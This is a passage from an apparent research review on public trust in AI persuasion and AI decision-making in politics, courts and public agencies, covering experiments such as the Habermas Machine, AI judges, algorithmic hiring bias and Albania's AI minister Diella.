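A newer experiment contradicts this result. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines debate a conspiracy theory about the pandemic with Claude Sonnet 4. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points when participants knew their partner was an AI, and by 13 when they believed it was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. The researchers had expected people to be more open to an AI. Confidence barely changed in a control group that chatted about the fire service.

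The source seems to have mattered a lot here, since the human label added nearly six points to an effect of about eight. Participants also considered the AI less neutral than the supposed human, the opposite of what the machine heuristic predicts. But they rated neutrality after the debate, so some may have called the AI biased because they disliked its arguments.

The size of the source effect is uncertain because the researchers excluded 87 people, about a third of the human-label group, who doubted that their partner was human. The people who remained may have been more trusting in general. If the 87 had changed their minds only as much as the AI group did, including them would shrink the gap from about 6 points to 4.

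Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why their results conflict with those of Boissin and colleagues. People may pay more attention to who is speaking when the subject is their own health, and they may have grown warier of chatbots since the earlier experiment. Another possible reason is that "an expert" could be an AI, while "a journalist" is clearly human. Whatever the reason, a label that doesn't affect beliefs about the Kennedy assassination may still affect beliefs about vaccines, which people have to act on.

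### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine writes a statement that people who disagree might all accept, whereas the AI in the experiments described so far argued for a position. Google DeepMind built the system and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it in Britain with 5,734 participants.

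Group members, usually five, privately write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts 16 possible group statements. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts. The system then counts these predicted rankings as votes and returns the winner. In most of the experiments, people could also criticise the winning statement, and the system then revised it.

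To compare the machine with humans, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The mediators were trained to write group statements and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred theirs. The other members saw one statement from the machine and one from the mediator. They preferred the machine's 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

This is a modest lead over amateurs. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the amateurs' 105, though people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but not reliably fairer as summaries of the group's opinions.

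It is also unclear how much the AI label affected the result. Tessler and colleagues report that participants knew an algorithm generated the group statements, but they do not say in the main article whether people comparing the two statements could see which one the human had written. If the statements were unlabelled, the 56% reflects the quality of the texts and any guesses about who wrote them. If they were labelled, the machine may have gained votes because it seemed impartial, or lost votes because people dislike political statements written by machines. A preference for its text is therefore not evidence that people trusted the machine.

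In other experiments, groups became less divided after using the system. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. This score rose by about eight points on average. It did not change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions, so the mediation itself seems to have helped.

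A human mediator may help as much as the machine. Groups that preferred the human's statement to the machine's converged in their views by a similar amount. According to *habermas machine*, an online explainer that draws on the paper's supplement, human and AI mediators raised agreement about equally overall.

The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for raising the minimum wage rose from 77% to 85% after the AI-mediated discussions, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no human mediators for comparison, so it can't show whether it mattered that the mediator was an AI.

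Later work helps explain why people liked the statements, and raises doubts about what that preference means. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the high approval to the simulated election, which picks the draft that the group is likely to rank highest. This suggests that people were responding to the statements' content rather than their source. In *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, Cohen and Kugelberg (2025) argue that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it was objective and misunderstood the choices behind its design, such as how it ranks statements.

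Participants had also already agreed to take part in a study. *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) asked 1,850 Germans how interested they would be in joining an online political discussion. Each person read descriptions of six tasks, such as summarising contributions or checking facts, which the researchers randomly assigned to human moderators or AI tools. People were willing to take part 47% of the time when humans did the task and 40% when AI did. They also expected a lower-quality discussion with AI. Of the 761 people who had little or no interest in at least one of the AI versions, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason.

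These results are compatible with the British ones, because people may like a machine's statement once they have read it and still avoid a discussion that a machine runs. If the people who distrust AI stay away, the remaining participants will make the system look more acceptable than it is.

### An experiment that separates source from content

Suppose an economist and a chatbot each write 200 words against raising the minimum wage to $15. Researchers randomly assign voters to read one of the texts, labelled as the economist's, as the chatbot's, or not labelled. The table shows invented results for the average drop in support for the increase, in points.

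| Text | Chatbot label | Economist label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the chatbot | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Written by the economist | 6 | 7 | 7 |

- Comparing the two labels on the same text gives the source effect. Here, the chatbot label costs one point whichever text it is attached to.
- Comparing the two texts without labels gives the content effect. The chatbot's text persuades people by three points more. Researchers should also ask readers who they think wrote it. When Gallegos and colleagues gave no label, 39% of readers assumed a human author and 31% an AI.
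- Comparing the two truthfully labelled texts gives 9 points for the chatbot and 7 for the economist. The chatbot wins by two points because its better text outweighs its less persuasive label. A researcher who tested only these two groups might announce that voters trust the chatbot more, when the label actually made its argument less persuasive.

Several weeks later, the researchers should ask everyone about the minimum wage again. Suppose the chatbot's text first lowered support by 9 points under one label and 10 under the other, and both effects are now 6 points. The argument would then have had a lasting influence, but the label would not. This could happen if people remember an argument for longer than they remember who made it. A group that reads neither text would show how much opinion changed for other reasons, such as the news.

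The trust questions should come after the first measure of support, so that they do not prompt people to think about the source while deciding. The order of these questions also matters, since in Aydin and Malle's second study the AI's disadvantage in trust was smaller among people who rated the AI before the human.

None of the experiments in this section makes all these comparisons. Costello, Pennycook and Rand measured belief two months later but did not vary the label. Gallegos, Boissin, Ballot and their colleagues varied the label but measured opinions only right after the message or conversation.

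### Persuasion without trust, and distrust without resistance

Persuasion does not prove trust. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six leading LLMs, and found that the models substantially influenced people's opinions. Such a result would not prove a company's claim that the public trusts its chatbot, because Aydin and Malle's participants shifted their views just as much for an adviser they approved of less.

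People who say they distrust AI can still be persuaded by it. Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) reports that the conspiracy dialogues worked even on people who strongly distrusted AI. An election regulator could therefore be wrong to treat AI-written campaign messages as harmless because most voters in a poll distrust chatbots. If campaigns had to label such messages, voters would know that AI wrote them, but Gallegos and colleagues' results suggest that the labels would do little to weaken the messages' influence.

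Distrust can still matter, as the warnings about ChatGPT's politics and the debates about COVID-19 show. It may also keep people from starting a conversation with an AI. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked only about imagined discussions, and here too people may act differently from how they say they would. In Boissin and colleagues' experiment, 47.5% of those assigned to the "expert" dropped out before the end, compared with 42.7% of those assigned to the AI.

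## Asking who should make political decisions

When a chatbot tells Anna that a $15 minimum wage would cost 5,000 jobs, she can ignore it. Suppose instead that her state passes a law under which an AI system sets the minimum wage every January, and the first year's wage is $13.20. Anna wanted $15 and her neighbour wanted to stay at $12, but the $13.20 minimum applies to both of them. A shop owner who pays less is breaking the law, whatever he thinks of the system.

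Because people can't reject a binding decision as they can reject advice, what matters now is perceived legitimacy, which political scientists divide into three parts:

- Input legitimacy depends on who had a say. Anna could complain that nobody asked workers or shop owners, and that she can't vote the system out.
- Throughput legitimacy depends on how the process ran, including whether it was fair and open to inspection. She could complain that the system gave no reasons for its figure and that nobody could appeal.
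- Output legitimacy depends on how good the result was. If low-paid workers earn more and few shops close, the system does well here even if it fails on the other two.

The usual arguments for an AI arbiter are that it can process more data than a politician and belongs to no party. These advantages could improve the quality of decisions and the process for making them, but they don't give citizens a say.

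### Dividing the EU budget

Starke and Lünich (2020) ran the first experiment on all three kinds of legitimacy for political decisions by AI. In April 2019, 572 members of a German online panel read a short text about how the European Union divides its annual budget. Everyone saw the same pie chart of the actual budget. In the last paragraph, 182 people read that politicians in the EU's institutions made the decision, 204 read that an AI system made it alone, and 186 read that the AI made proposals and the politicians decided which to pass.

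Participants then rated statements from 1 to 5. For input, they said whether people like them could influence the decision. For throughput, they said whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. For output, they said whether the process would achieve goals such as protecting the environment and, separately, whether they accepted and agreed with the decision. The table shows how far each AI version scored above or below politicians deciding alone. An asterisk marks differences that could be due to chance.

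| Measure | AI alone | Politicians choosing among AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Input | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Throughput | −0.35 | −0.07* |
| Output: achieving the goals | −0.22 | −0.08* |
| Output: approving of the decision | −0.35 | +0.03* |

The AI on its own did worse than politicians on every measure. When politicians made the final decision, only input legitimacy was lower. EU politicians averaged just 1.90 out of 5 on input legitimacy, but people thought an AI would listen to them even less.

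All three groups saw the same pie chart of the budget, but people approved of the budget less when they read that an AI would draw it up. This surprised the researchers, who had expected people to rate the AI's results above the politicians'. Better results may therefore not be enough to make an AI's decisions seem legitimate, because people judge results partly by who decided.

Participants read that the AI would use "all available data" to deliver "optimal results", but not what would make a budget optimal. A farmer and a climate scientist would want very different budgets, and participants had to guess whose goals the AI would pursue. Some of their distrust may have come from this missing information rather than from the use of AI. The panel consisted of unpaid volunteers, 59% of whom had a university-level education, and they answered more than three years before ChatGPT appeared.

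### Choosing sites for wind turbines

A decision about a wind farm affects the people living nearby more directly than the EU budget affects most Germans. In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) surveyed 1,205 Germans about a decision of this kind, with quotas for age, gender and education. They ran the survey in the summer of 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had disrupted Germany's gas supply.

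Half the participants read that an AI would propose sites for new turbines, using technical and geographical data and data on local acceptance of wind power. The other half read that a citizens' council would choose the sites. In both versions, officials at the regional authority had to approve the choice.

The version with AI scored 2.78 out of 5 on input legitimacy, and the version with the council scored 3.01. The two scored nearly the same on throughput legitimacy and on both measures of output legitimacy. As with the EU budget, people objected to AI proposals only because they felt they had less of a say.

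Even that small loss on input partly reflects the comparison with a citizens' council, which is an unusually open way to plan a wind farm. Lünich and colleagues note that the gap might shrink in a comparison with ordinary planning procedures. The AI did take local opinion into account, but only as data, and residents may not feel that having their opinions measured counts as being asked for them.

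The researchers also tested whether an emergency would make people more willing to accept AI. Some participants read a quotation from Germany's economics minister, who described energy as a weapon. The quotation made no clear difference to how they judged either process.

Participants' opinions of wind power mattered far more to their approval of the decision than whether the council or the AI made it. Approval rose by 0.88 points for each extra point in favour of wind power on a five-point scale, but changed by less than 0.1 when the AI replaced the council. People who dislike wind turbines will probably dislike a decision to build more of them, whoever picks the sites. But opinions of wind power were much less strongly linked to input legitimacy, so people who disliked the decision could still recognise that they had had a say in it.

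The near-equal results for the two processes are surprising, because only about 15% of people in another German survey, which Lünich and colleagues cite, favoured using AI in political decisions. People answering that survey's general question may have imagined a machine replacing politicians, whereas the wind farm scenario left the final decision to officials.

### Wanting help but not a ruler

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public views on AI, asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like their community to handle decisions. In this 2026 survey, Round 9 of its Global Dialogues, 49.7% wanted an AI to help them understand the issues while they decided. Only 8.4% wanted a human to decide on their behalf, and 3.7% wanted an AI to do so. Yet 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives.

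These seemingly conflicting answers can be consistent because the two questions compared AI with different alternatives. The question about representatives compared it with a politician, while the question about community decisions also let people choose to decide for themselves. Suppose Anna rates her own judgment on local affairs at 8 out of 10, an AI's at 6 and her representative's at 4. She would agree that the AI could do better than the representative and still not want it to decide for her. Almost a third of the participants, at minimum, must have held both of these views, since 36.6% thought that AI could do better but only 3.7% wanted it to decide.

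Most people who refused to hand decisions to an AI would not have handed them to a human either. Of the 12.1% who wanted someone else to decide, about three in ten (3.7% of all respondents) chose the AI. This group clearly preferred humans, but the preference is much weaker than it looks from the 3.7% alone.

Other answers suggest that better decisions would not remove the objection. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. A popular explanation was that humans should decide because they have to live with the consequences and the AI doesn't. This is an argument about input, so it would apply even to an AI that never made a mistake.

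People were much keener on AI as an assistant. For decisions on how to spend local taxes, 47.8% wanted help from an AI and 28.0% wanted help from a human. For rules about online content, the figures were 40.9% and 22.2%. People also distinguished between assisting and deciding when asked about finding agreement, which is the Habermas Machine's task. While 38.0% said that AI should look for common ground whenever that might be useful, only 13.5% would base new policies or rules on what it found.

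The sample does not represent the world's population, because participants came from an online survey platform and 67% were under 35. Young people tend to be more open to AI in politics, so a representative sample would probably have been less enthusiastic.

### AI in parliament

National surveys also show that people prefer algorithms to advise rather than decide, but the strength of this preference varies. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) surveyed 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan in November 2024. Participants rated two uses of AI from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely").

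| Use of AI | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting members of parliament to take better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

All four averages are below the midpoint of 3, so on average neither public favoured AI even as an adviser. In the UK, nearly four in five people rejected the second idea outright, and almost half rejected the first. Japanese respondents distinguished much less between the two. The word "robots" in the second item may have put some people off, since it suggests a machine sitting in parliament rather than software that calculates a budget.

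Pickering and colleagues found that people in Japan and the UK who trusted their government more were also more willing to let AI advise members of parliament. In Japan, they were also more willing to let AI replace members of parliament, while in the UK, trust in government made no clear difference to views on replacement. The study found no sign that people who have lost faith in politicians are more supportive of AI. People who distrust the government may expect it to misuse the AI.

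In the UK, people further to the right were slightly more supportive of both uses of AI in parliament. Other things being equal, someone at 8 on a left–right scale from 0 to 10 was on average about a quarter of a point more supportive than someone at 2. In Japan, political position made no reliable difference.

People's idea of democracy may matter more than their satisfaction with it. In *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, König (2022) asked 1,115 Germans about six uses of AI, from routine office work in public administration to making decisions in place of politicians. Only routine office work scored above the midpoint of the scale. For the most far-reaching uses, about one person in ten was at the midpoint or higher.

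König also measured support for five ideas of democracy and compared it with support for AI in place of politicians.

| Idea of democracy | What its supporters want | Support for AI replacing politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Many competing views, and a constant chance to challenge decisions | Lower |
| Populist | Politics that carries out the one true will of the people | Lower |
| Technocratic | Experts who find the best policy | No clear link |
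| Post-democratic | Professional politicians who govern without bothering citizens | Higher |
| Majoritarian-relativist | A government that gives people whatever they currently want | Higher |

He had expected people who want experts in charge to welcome AI, since technocracy and AI are both meant to give the best answer from the available knowledge. Perhaps these people are thinking of human experts. Those who did welcome AI tended to care less about how a decision is made, as long as it satisfies people. The strongest link was with a liberal idea of democracy, and people who held that idea tended to welcome AI less. They expect politics to include a continuing argument about what the goals should be, whereas an AI finds the best way to reach a goal that someone has already set.

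These links appeared only for AI that replaces politicians. Whether people accepted AI in offices or as an adviser depended mostly on how optimistic they were about AI in general. Since optimism about AI can grow with everyday use, resistance to AI advisers may fade faster than resistance to replacing politicians with AI. Dissatisfaction with politics explained very little, much as in the UK and Japan.

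König's results look very different from those of 2021 polls by IE University in Spain, which suggested that about half of Europeans would replace members of parliament with AI. But according to König, the pollsters asked whether people favoured reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI. Someone who only wanted a smaller parliament could have said yes.

### Accepting a decision after losing

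Half the participants in the Global Dialogues wanted to decide for themselves with help from an AI, but a community can have only one minimum wage, so some people will not get the one they chose. Political scientists call their willingness to accept the decision as legitimate "losers' consent".

This is the hardest test of an arbiter, because people who like a decision have little reason to resist it. Suppose 60 people out of 100 like a ruling and 40 dislike it, and two arbiters each persuade 66 people to accept their authority:

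| Arbiter | Winners who accept | Losers who accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 66 |
| B | 42 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 66 |

B is better at settling disputes than A, even though their total ratings are equal, because 16 losers don't accept B's ruling, compared with 28 for A. A survey that reported only the totals would not show this difference. The 18 winners who doubt B's authority will still go along with a ruling they like. An AI with a small partisan gap could be an arbiter like B, even if its average rating were no better than a human's.

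Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied losers' consent, the willingness to accept a decision after losing a vote, in an experiment with 181 Americans. Participants voted on three proposals: raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and giving domestic applicants strong priority over foreign ones. They then saw a simulated majority decision that always went against their vote.

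Beforehand, about half of the participants had a spoken interview of around 45 minutes with an AI about their lives, work and opinions. Separately, about half explored a map of other people's views after voting. The map showed each interviewed person as a cartoon figure, placed according to how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. Participants had to open the profiles of three people with low, medium and high support, where they could hear recordings of them talking about their experiences; a nurse might describe staff shortages, for example.

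People who saw the map trusted the outcome more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and better understood how the group had reached it (0.77). They were also somewhat more willing to abide by the decision (0.34), but that estimate is less certain. Their opinions on the policies themselves hardly changed. This is an example of losers' consent, since they still disagreed with the decision but viewed it more favorably.

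The increase of 0.71 in trust applies only to people who had not had the interview. The researchers estimated the effects with an equation that includes a separate term for having both:

trust = baseline + a × interview + 0.71 × map − 0.53 × (interview and map)

Here, "interview" and "map" are 1 for people who had them and 0 for the rest. The map adds 0.71 for someone without an interview, but only 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53) for someone with one. The interview made people feel more heard (0.51), but Fulay and colleagues suggest that it also made them feel more invested in the process, so they took the defeat harder.

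The experiment can't show whether people accept defeat more easily from an AI than from a human, because the AI only interviewed people and predicted their opinions, while a supposed majority vote decided the outcome. There was also no human interviewer for comparison, so the map might have worked just as well if students had made the recordings.

The researchers had also chosen the profiles on the map so that average support matched the announced result. A supporter of the $30 wage saw that most people on the map opposed it, so the defeat looked honest. People without the map saw only the announcement, and one of them called the process a rigged "black box". That person was right, because the researchers had fixed every result in advance. Trust in the outcome rose among people who saw the map, even though the map was misleading.

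A direct test would be to tell people who want a $15 minimum wage that it will stay at $12, and randomly assign them to hear that an AI, the state legislature or voters in a referendum made the decision. Participants in the two German experiments instead judged a budget and a set of wind farms without learning whether their side had won or lost.

### Albania's AI minister

Public procurement seems well suited to decisions by algorithm. In a country with widespread bribery, losing bidders may suspect that the winner bribed an official. An algorithm has no relatives to favor and nothing to gain from a bribe, so losing bidders might believe that its decision was fair.

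Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made such a promise in September 2025, when he named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella would assess every bid independently and objectively, and make Albania a country where public tenders are "100% free of corruption". Its appeal was that an AI has no personal interests or relatives, according to Nasha Niva's *In Albania, developers of the first virtual AI minister*, which cites the *New York Times*. Before the appointment, Diella was a chatbot that guided people through the government's online services.

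A week after the announcement, an animated figure in traditional Albanian dress appeared on the screens in parliament to deliver a speech. The speech, reported by the German broadcaster DW, included the line "Judge me not by my origin, but by my function," an appeal to output legitimacy. Opposition members banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. Fortune (2025) reports that the cabinet's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament while the opposition boycotted the vote.

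Critics objected mainly to how the appointment was made. A commentary in European Western Balkans (2025) pointed out that Albanian law has no provision for an AI minister, that the government had held no public debate, and that no independent watchdog checks how the system works. Diella has no party, but Rama, who is responsible for it, leads one. According to Startmag, Albania's Constitutional Court was due to consider on 2 June 2026 whether the appointment is constitutional. The actor whose face and voice Diella uses has also gone to court, DW reports. She says she agreed to their use in a chatbot for a year and was never told they would be used for a minister.

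Diella has little track record in its assigned role. In August 2026, almost a year after its appointment, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still said that Diella would "eventually" evaluate tenders. An undated notice from the government's Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, likewise describes the use of AI in procurement as a goal for the following autumn.

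Outside assessments are hard to reconcile with this. A *New York Times* article, as reported by Alfapress, quotes experts from the German Council on Foreign Relations, who said in December 2025 that Diella, the AI minister, had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. The same article says nobody can measure how much corruption Diella has prevented.

Prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks. In December 2025, prosecutors took measures against eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). Tirana Times (2026) reports that in August 2026 police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors describe as a central figure in the group.

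These are accusations, and they concern the agency's own contracts, not any decision by Diella. But they show a weakness in the original promise. Although Diella has no relatives, the officials who build and run it do, and a losing bidder would have to trust them too. Rama has not changed course, and in November 2026 he announced that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would join Diella in a new procurement system, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

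## Testing trust in automated courts and public agencies

Courts and public agencies decide individual cases, such as who pays a fine, who waits for trial in jail and whose child gets a kindergarten place. Some of the people affected have reason to expect bias from a human official, and a machine presented as impartial should appeal most to them. Critics of automation worry that this appearance of neutrality will make people less likely to get angry about unfair decisions or blame anyone for them.

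### Red-light cameras and the police

The theory of representative bureaucracy holds that citizens view public services more favourably when officials share their background. Miller and Keiser (2021) built on this theory in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, using traffic enforcement to test whether people prefer a machine when the officials don't resemble them. Police in the US stop Black drivers disproportionately often, according to Rutgers' *Support for Traffic Cameras Increases*.

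*Humans or Machines*, a conference paper that appears to describe the same experiment, gives the scenario, a mock local news story about a city deciding whether to use police officers or a camera to catch drivers who keep running a red light and causing accidents. Black respondents who saw a photograph of a local police force that did not represent them racially rated the camera as fairer than the police. White respondents' ratings showed no such difference.

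The Black respondents' reasons suggest that they were thinking of more than impartial judgment. Those who had seen the unrepresentative force were more likely to say that concern about police searching drivers, which a camera can't do, had affected their ratings. To find out whether the machine's judgment mattered, researchers could add a third option, in which an officer watches the footage from an office and mails the fine. If Black respondents rated that officer as highly as the camera, they would be objecting to the roadside stop rather than to human judgment.

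Support for cameras also varied with views of police bias in the survey of 1,468 American adults that Rutgers describes. It was 78% among people who agreed that racial profiling occurs, 83% among those who disapproved of profiling, and 61% among the 8% who strongly approved of it.

But in a later conjoint experiment on decisions by public officials, published in 2023, people preferred minority officials to AI, especially if they belonged to a racial minority themselves. When no official from their own group was available, members of racial minorities had no clear preference between AI and an official from another group. A police department that installed cameras instead of hiring more Black officers might therefore be giving Black residents their second choice.

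### Kidneys and kindergarten places

Research from 2026 looked at decisions about scarce resources, such as kidneys and kindergarten places. People valued impartiality in these decisions and thought AI was more capable of it than humans, but they still preferred a human decision-maker. This preference reversed when the researchers drew attention to possible human biases.

This reversal may help explain the result for cameras, since a photograph of an unrepresentative police force also reminds people of possible bias. Without a reminder, someone asked about allocating kidneys may picture a conscientious doctor who would notice that a patient has three small children. After a reminder, they may instead picture a doctor who moves a friend up the list. The AI is the same in both cases, so the change in preference shows that people came to think worse of the human. A government could therefore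 win support for an allocation algorithm by talking about biased officials, even if the algorithm were no fairer.

Algorithms also have alternatives besides human officials. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, asked parents about several ways for schools to allocate scarce resources: predictive algorithms, administrative rules, lotteries, petitions from families and professional judgment. A lottery prevents favouritism without AI, so parents who prefer an algorithm to a head teacher may just want a procedure that nobody can manipulate.

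### A hearing before an AI judge

In 1977 the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato speculated that ordinary people might see the law as more impartial if computers took over much of judges' work. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) found the opposite in two experiments with Americans.

The 1,710 participants in the first experiment read about John Smith, aged 25, in one of three cases:

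- He wants a refund for a $2,500 camera because he sees a smudge on the lens.
- He asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car.
- He asks for a lighter sentence for manslaughter, because a bank teller died of a heart attack when he waved a gun at her during a robbery.

John always loses his case, getting no refund, no bail or the maximum sentence. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John could speak at a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow the reasoning. They described both kinds of judge as highly competent. At a hearing before the algorithm, John speaks to a computer that transcribes his words.

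Participants rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7, and the algorithm averaged 0.47 points lower than the human. The researchers had thought people might accept an algorithm more readily for a damaged camera than for a prison sentence, but the gap did not differ reliably between the cases. This is surprising, given that about seven in ten people in the Global Dialogues survey said AI should never set a criminal sentence.

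The second experiment used only the bail case, with 5,086 people. The researchers' estimates give these average ratings:

| | Human judge | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Hearing | 4.9 | 4.3 |

People rated both the human and the AI judge as fairer when the judge held a hearing, so they did not regard speaking to a machine as pointless. But they still rated an AI judge that held a hearing as less fair than a human judge who did not.

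Making the reasoning easy to follow also raised ratings. Chen and colleagues suggest that courts could use such improvements to make up for the AI's disadvantage, which they call "algorithmic offsetting". Suppose an AI judge holds a hearing and gives a decision that John can follow, while a human judge does neither. If the average effects in the bail experiment simply add up, the AI's advantage is:

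−0.58 (for being an AI) + 0.29 (for the hearing) + 0.30 (for clear reasoning) = 0.01

An AI judge that holds hearings and explains its decisions would seem about as fair as a human judge who does neither. This comparison favours the AI, because a human judge can also do both, and it is realistic only where human judges are too busy to do so. In a court that already gives defendants a hearing, replacing the human judge with an AI would make the procedure seem less fair.

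The gap was related more to participants' doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than to a belief that only a human could understand John or let him have his say. Bigman and Gray, by contrast, had traced people's aversion to machines making moral decisions to the machines' apparent lack of feelings. If accuracy is the main concern, evidence that AI judges make fewer mistakes could reduce the gap. But this part of the analysis was exploratory, and participants doubted the AI even after reading that it was very accurate. Accuracy is also hard to prove for bail, because nobody can find out whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have fled if released.

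In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) varied how much of a decision officials left to a machine in predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Their work suggests that more human oversight can make automated public decisions seem fairer.

### Anger at a biased algorithm

Amazon developed an algorithm to screen job applications that marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon scrapped the algorithm and says it never used it. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues used this case to test whether people are less angry when a machine discriminates than when a person does (*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, 2022).

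In one study, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women. Some read that an algorithm had systematically given women lower ratings at the first stage of hiring, and others read that a human resources specialist had done so. On a scale from 0 to 100, their outrage at the discrimination averaged 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the specialist.

The difference seems to come from the motives people attribute to the algorithm and the human. Participants rated the algorithm 59 for prejudice and the HR specialist 75, and the gap in outrage disappeared once the researchers accounted for these ratings. They found the same pattern with discrimination based on race and age, and in a broad British sample of 1,503 people. Among workers at Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap in outrage, so a lack of technical knowledge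 does not explain it.

The algorithm lost its advantage when people had reason to suspect its makers. Another study told some participants about the company that had programmed it:

| Who discriminated | Average outrage (1–7) |
|---|---|
| HR specialist | 5.85 |
| Algorithm from a company known for treating women badly | 5.83 |
| Algorithm, makers not described | 5.52 |
| Algorithm from a company run by women and known for equal treatment | 4.96 |

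DiGiuseppe and Robison found that facts about Sam Altman had a similar effect on ChatGPT's persuasiveness. In both cases, people judged the machine partly by the people behind it. An unfair employer therefore has an incentive to buy its software from a company with a good reputation, since the same discrimination would then cause less anger.

Using an algorithm may do less to protect the employer itself. Bigman and colleagues also measured outrage at the company rather than at the discrimination. Before participants learned of any bias, they were angrier at a company that used an algorithm than at one that used an HR specialist (24 against 11). Learning of the bias raised their anger less for the company with the algorithm, and the two companies ended up with scores of 65 and 60, a difference that could be due to chance. In other studies, people judged a discriminating company slightly less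 harshly if it had used an algorithm, and were less likely to hold it legally liable.

The evidence is mixed on whether people see less prejudice in machines. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported four studies, with 1,252 participants, in which people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Bigman also worked on the project with the opposite finding, so a disagreement between rival laboratories can't explain the contradiction.

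### The same loan decisions from an analyst and a model

People also judge a machine's unfairness more harshly than a person's in some respects. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed 179 Americans predictions of whether ten loan applicants would repay. Half read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and the others read that a statistical model had.

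Participants guessed how accurate each prediction was, then learned whether the applicant had repaid. Everyone saw the same applicants and the same number of errors. The analyst or model wrongly predicted that four applicants would default. For some participants, these were two men and two women. For the rest, all four were women, and every woman had been predicted to default.

Before the first error, there was no reliable difference between the model and the analyst. Afterward, participants rated the model as less fair (d = −0.33) and harder to understand (−0.41), and were less willing to let a bank use it (−0.53), although its predictions were identical to the analyst's. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people lose confidence in an algorithm when they see it make a mistake.

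Mok and colleagues conclude that people penalise a machine more than a human for bias. After a first error from the biased predictions, perceived fairness fell more for the model than for the analyst (d = −0.43). After a first error from the unbiased predictions, the declines did not differ reliably. But the first biased error was a single woman wrongly refused a loan, so many participants may not have recognised a pattern of bias yet. Each of the four groups also had only about 45 people, too few to show that the gap between model and analyst was larger when the errors were biased.

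The written comments suggest that some people noticed the bias and others missed it. One person who had seen the model reject women called it sexist, while another who had seen the analyst do the same wrote, "I thought they were generally fair and accurate." In this experiment, people's image of the human analyst made them less likely to object to unfair decisions than their image of the model did.

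These results are compatible with the lower outrage that Bigman and colleagues found. Outrage depends on motive, but people can judge a decision unfair whatever the motive, so they may feel less anger at a biased algorithm and still call it unfair and want the bank to drop it. The participants also learned about the bias in different ways. Bigman and colleagues told them that women had received lower ratings, while Mok and colleagues let people discover the errors for themselves.

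Less anger could still matter politically, because outraged people may be more likely to protest, boycott a company or demand an investigation than people who merely consider a system unfair. Neither experiment measured whether people would act.

### Blame for a judge's mistake

Legal scholars have feared that officials will follow algorithms to escape blame. If a judge releases a defendant whom an algorithm rated as dangerous and he commits another crime, the warning is on record, but if she follows the algorithm's advice and things go wrong, she can point to the score.

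Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether the public would actually excuse the judge. In their scenario, a judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. Depending on the version participants read, the judge decided alone or with advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. In the versions with advice, the judge either followed a recommendation to grant probation or rejected one to imprison the man.

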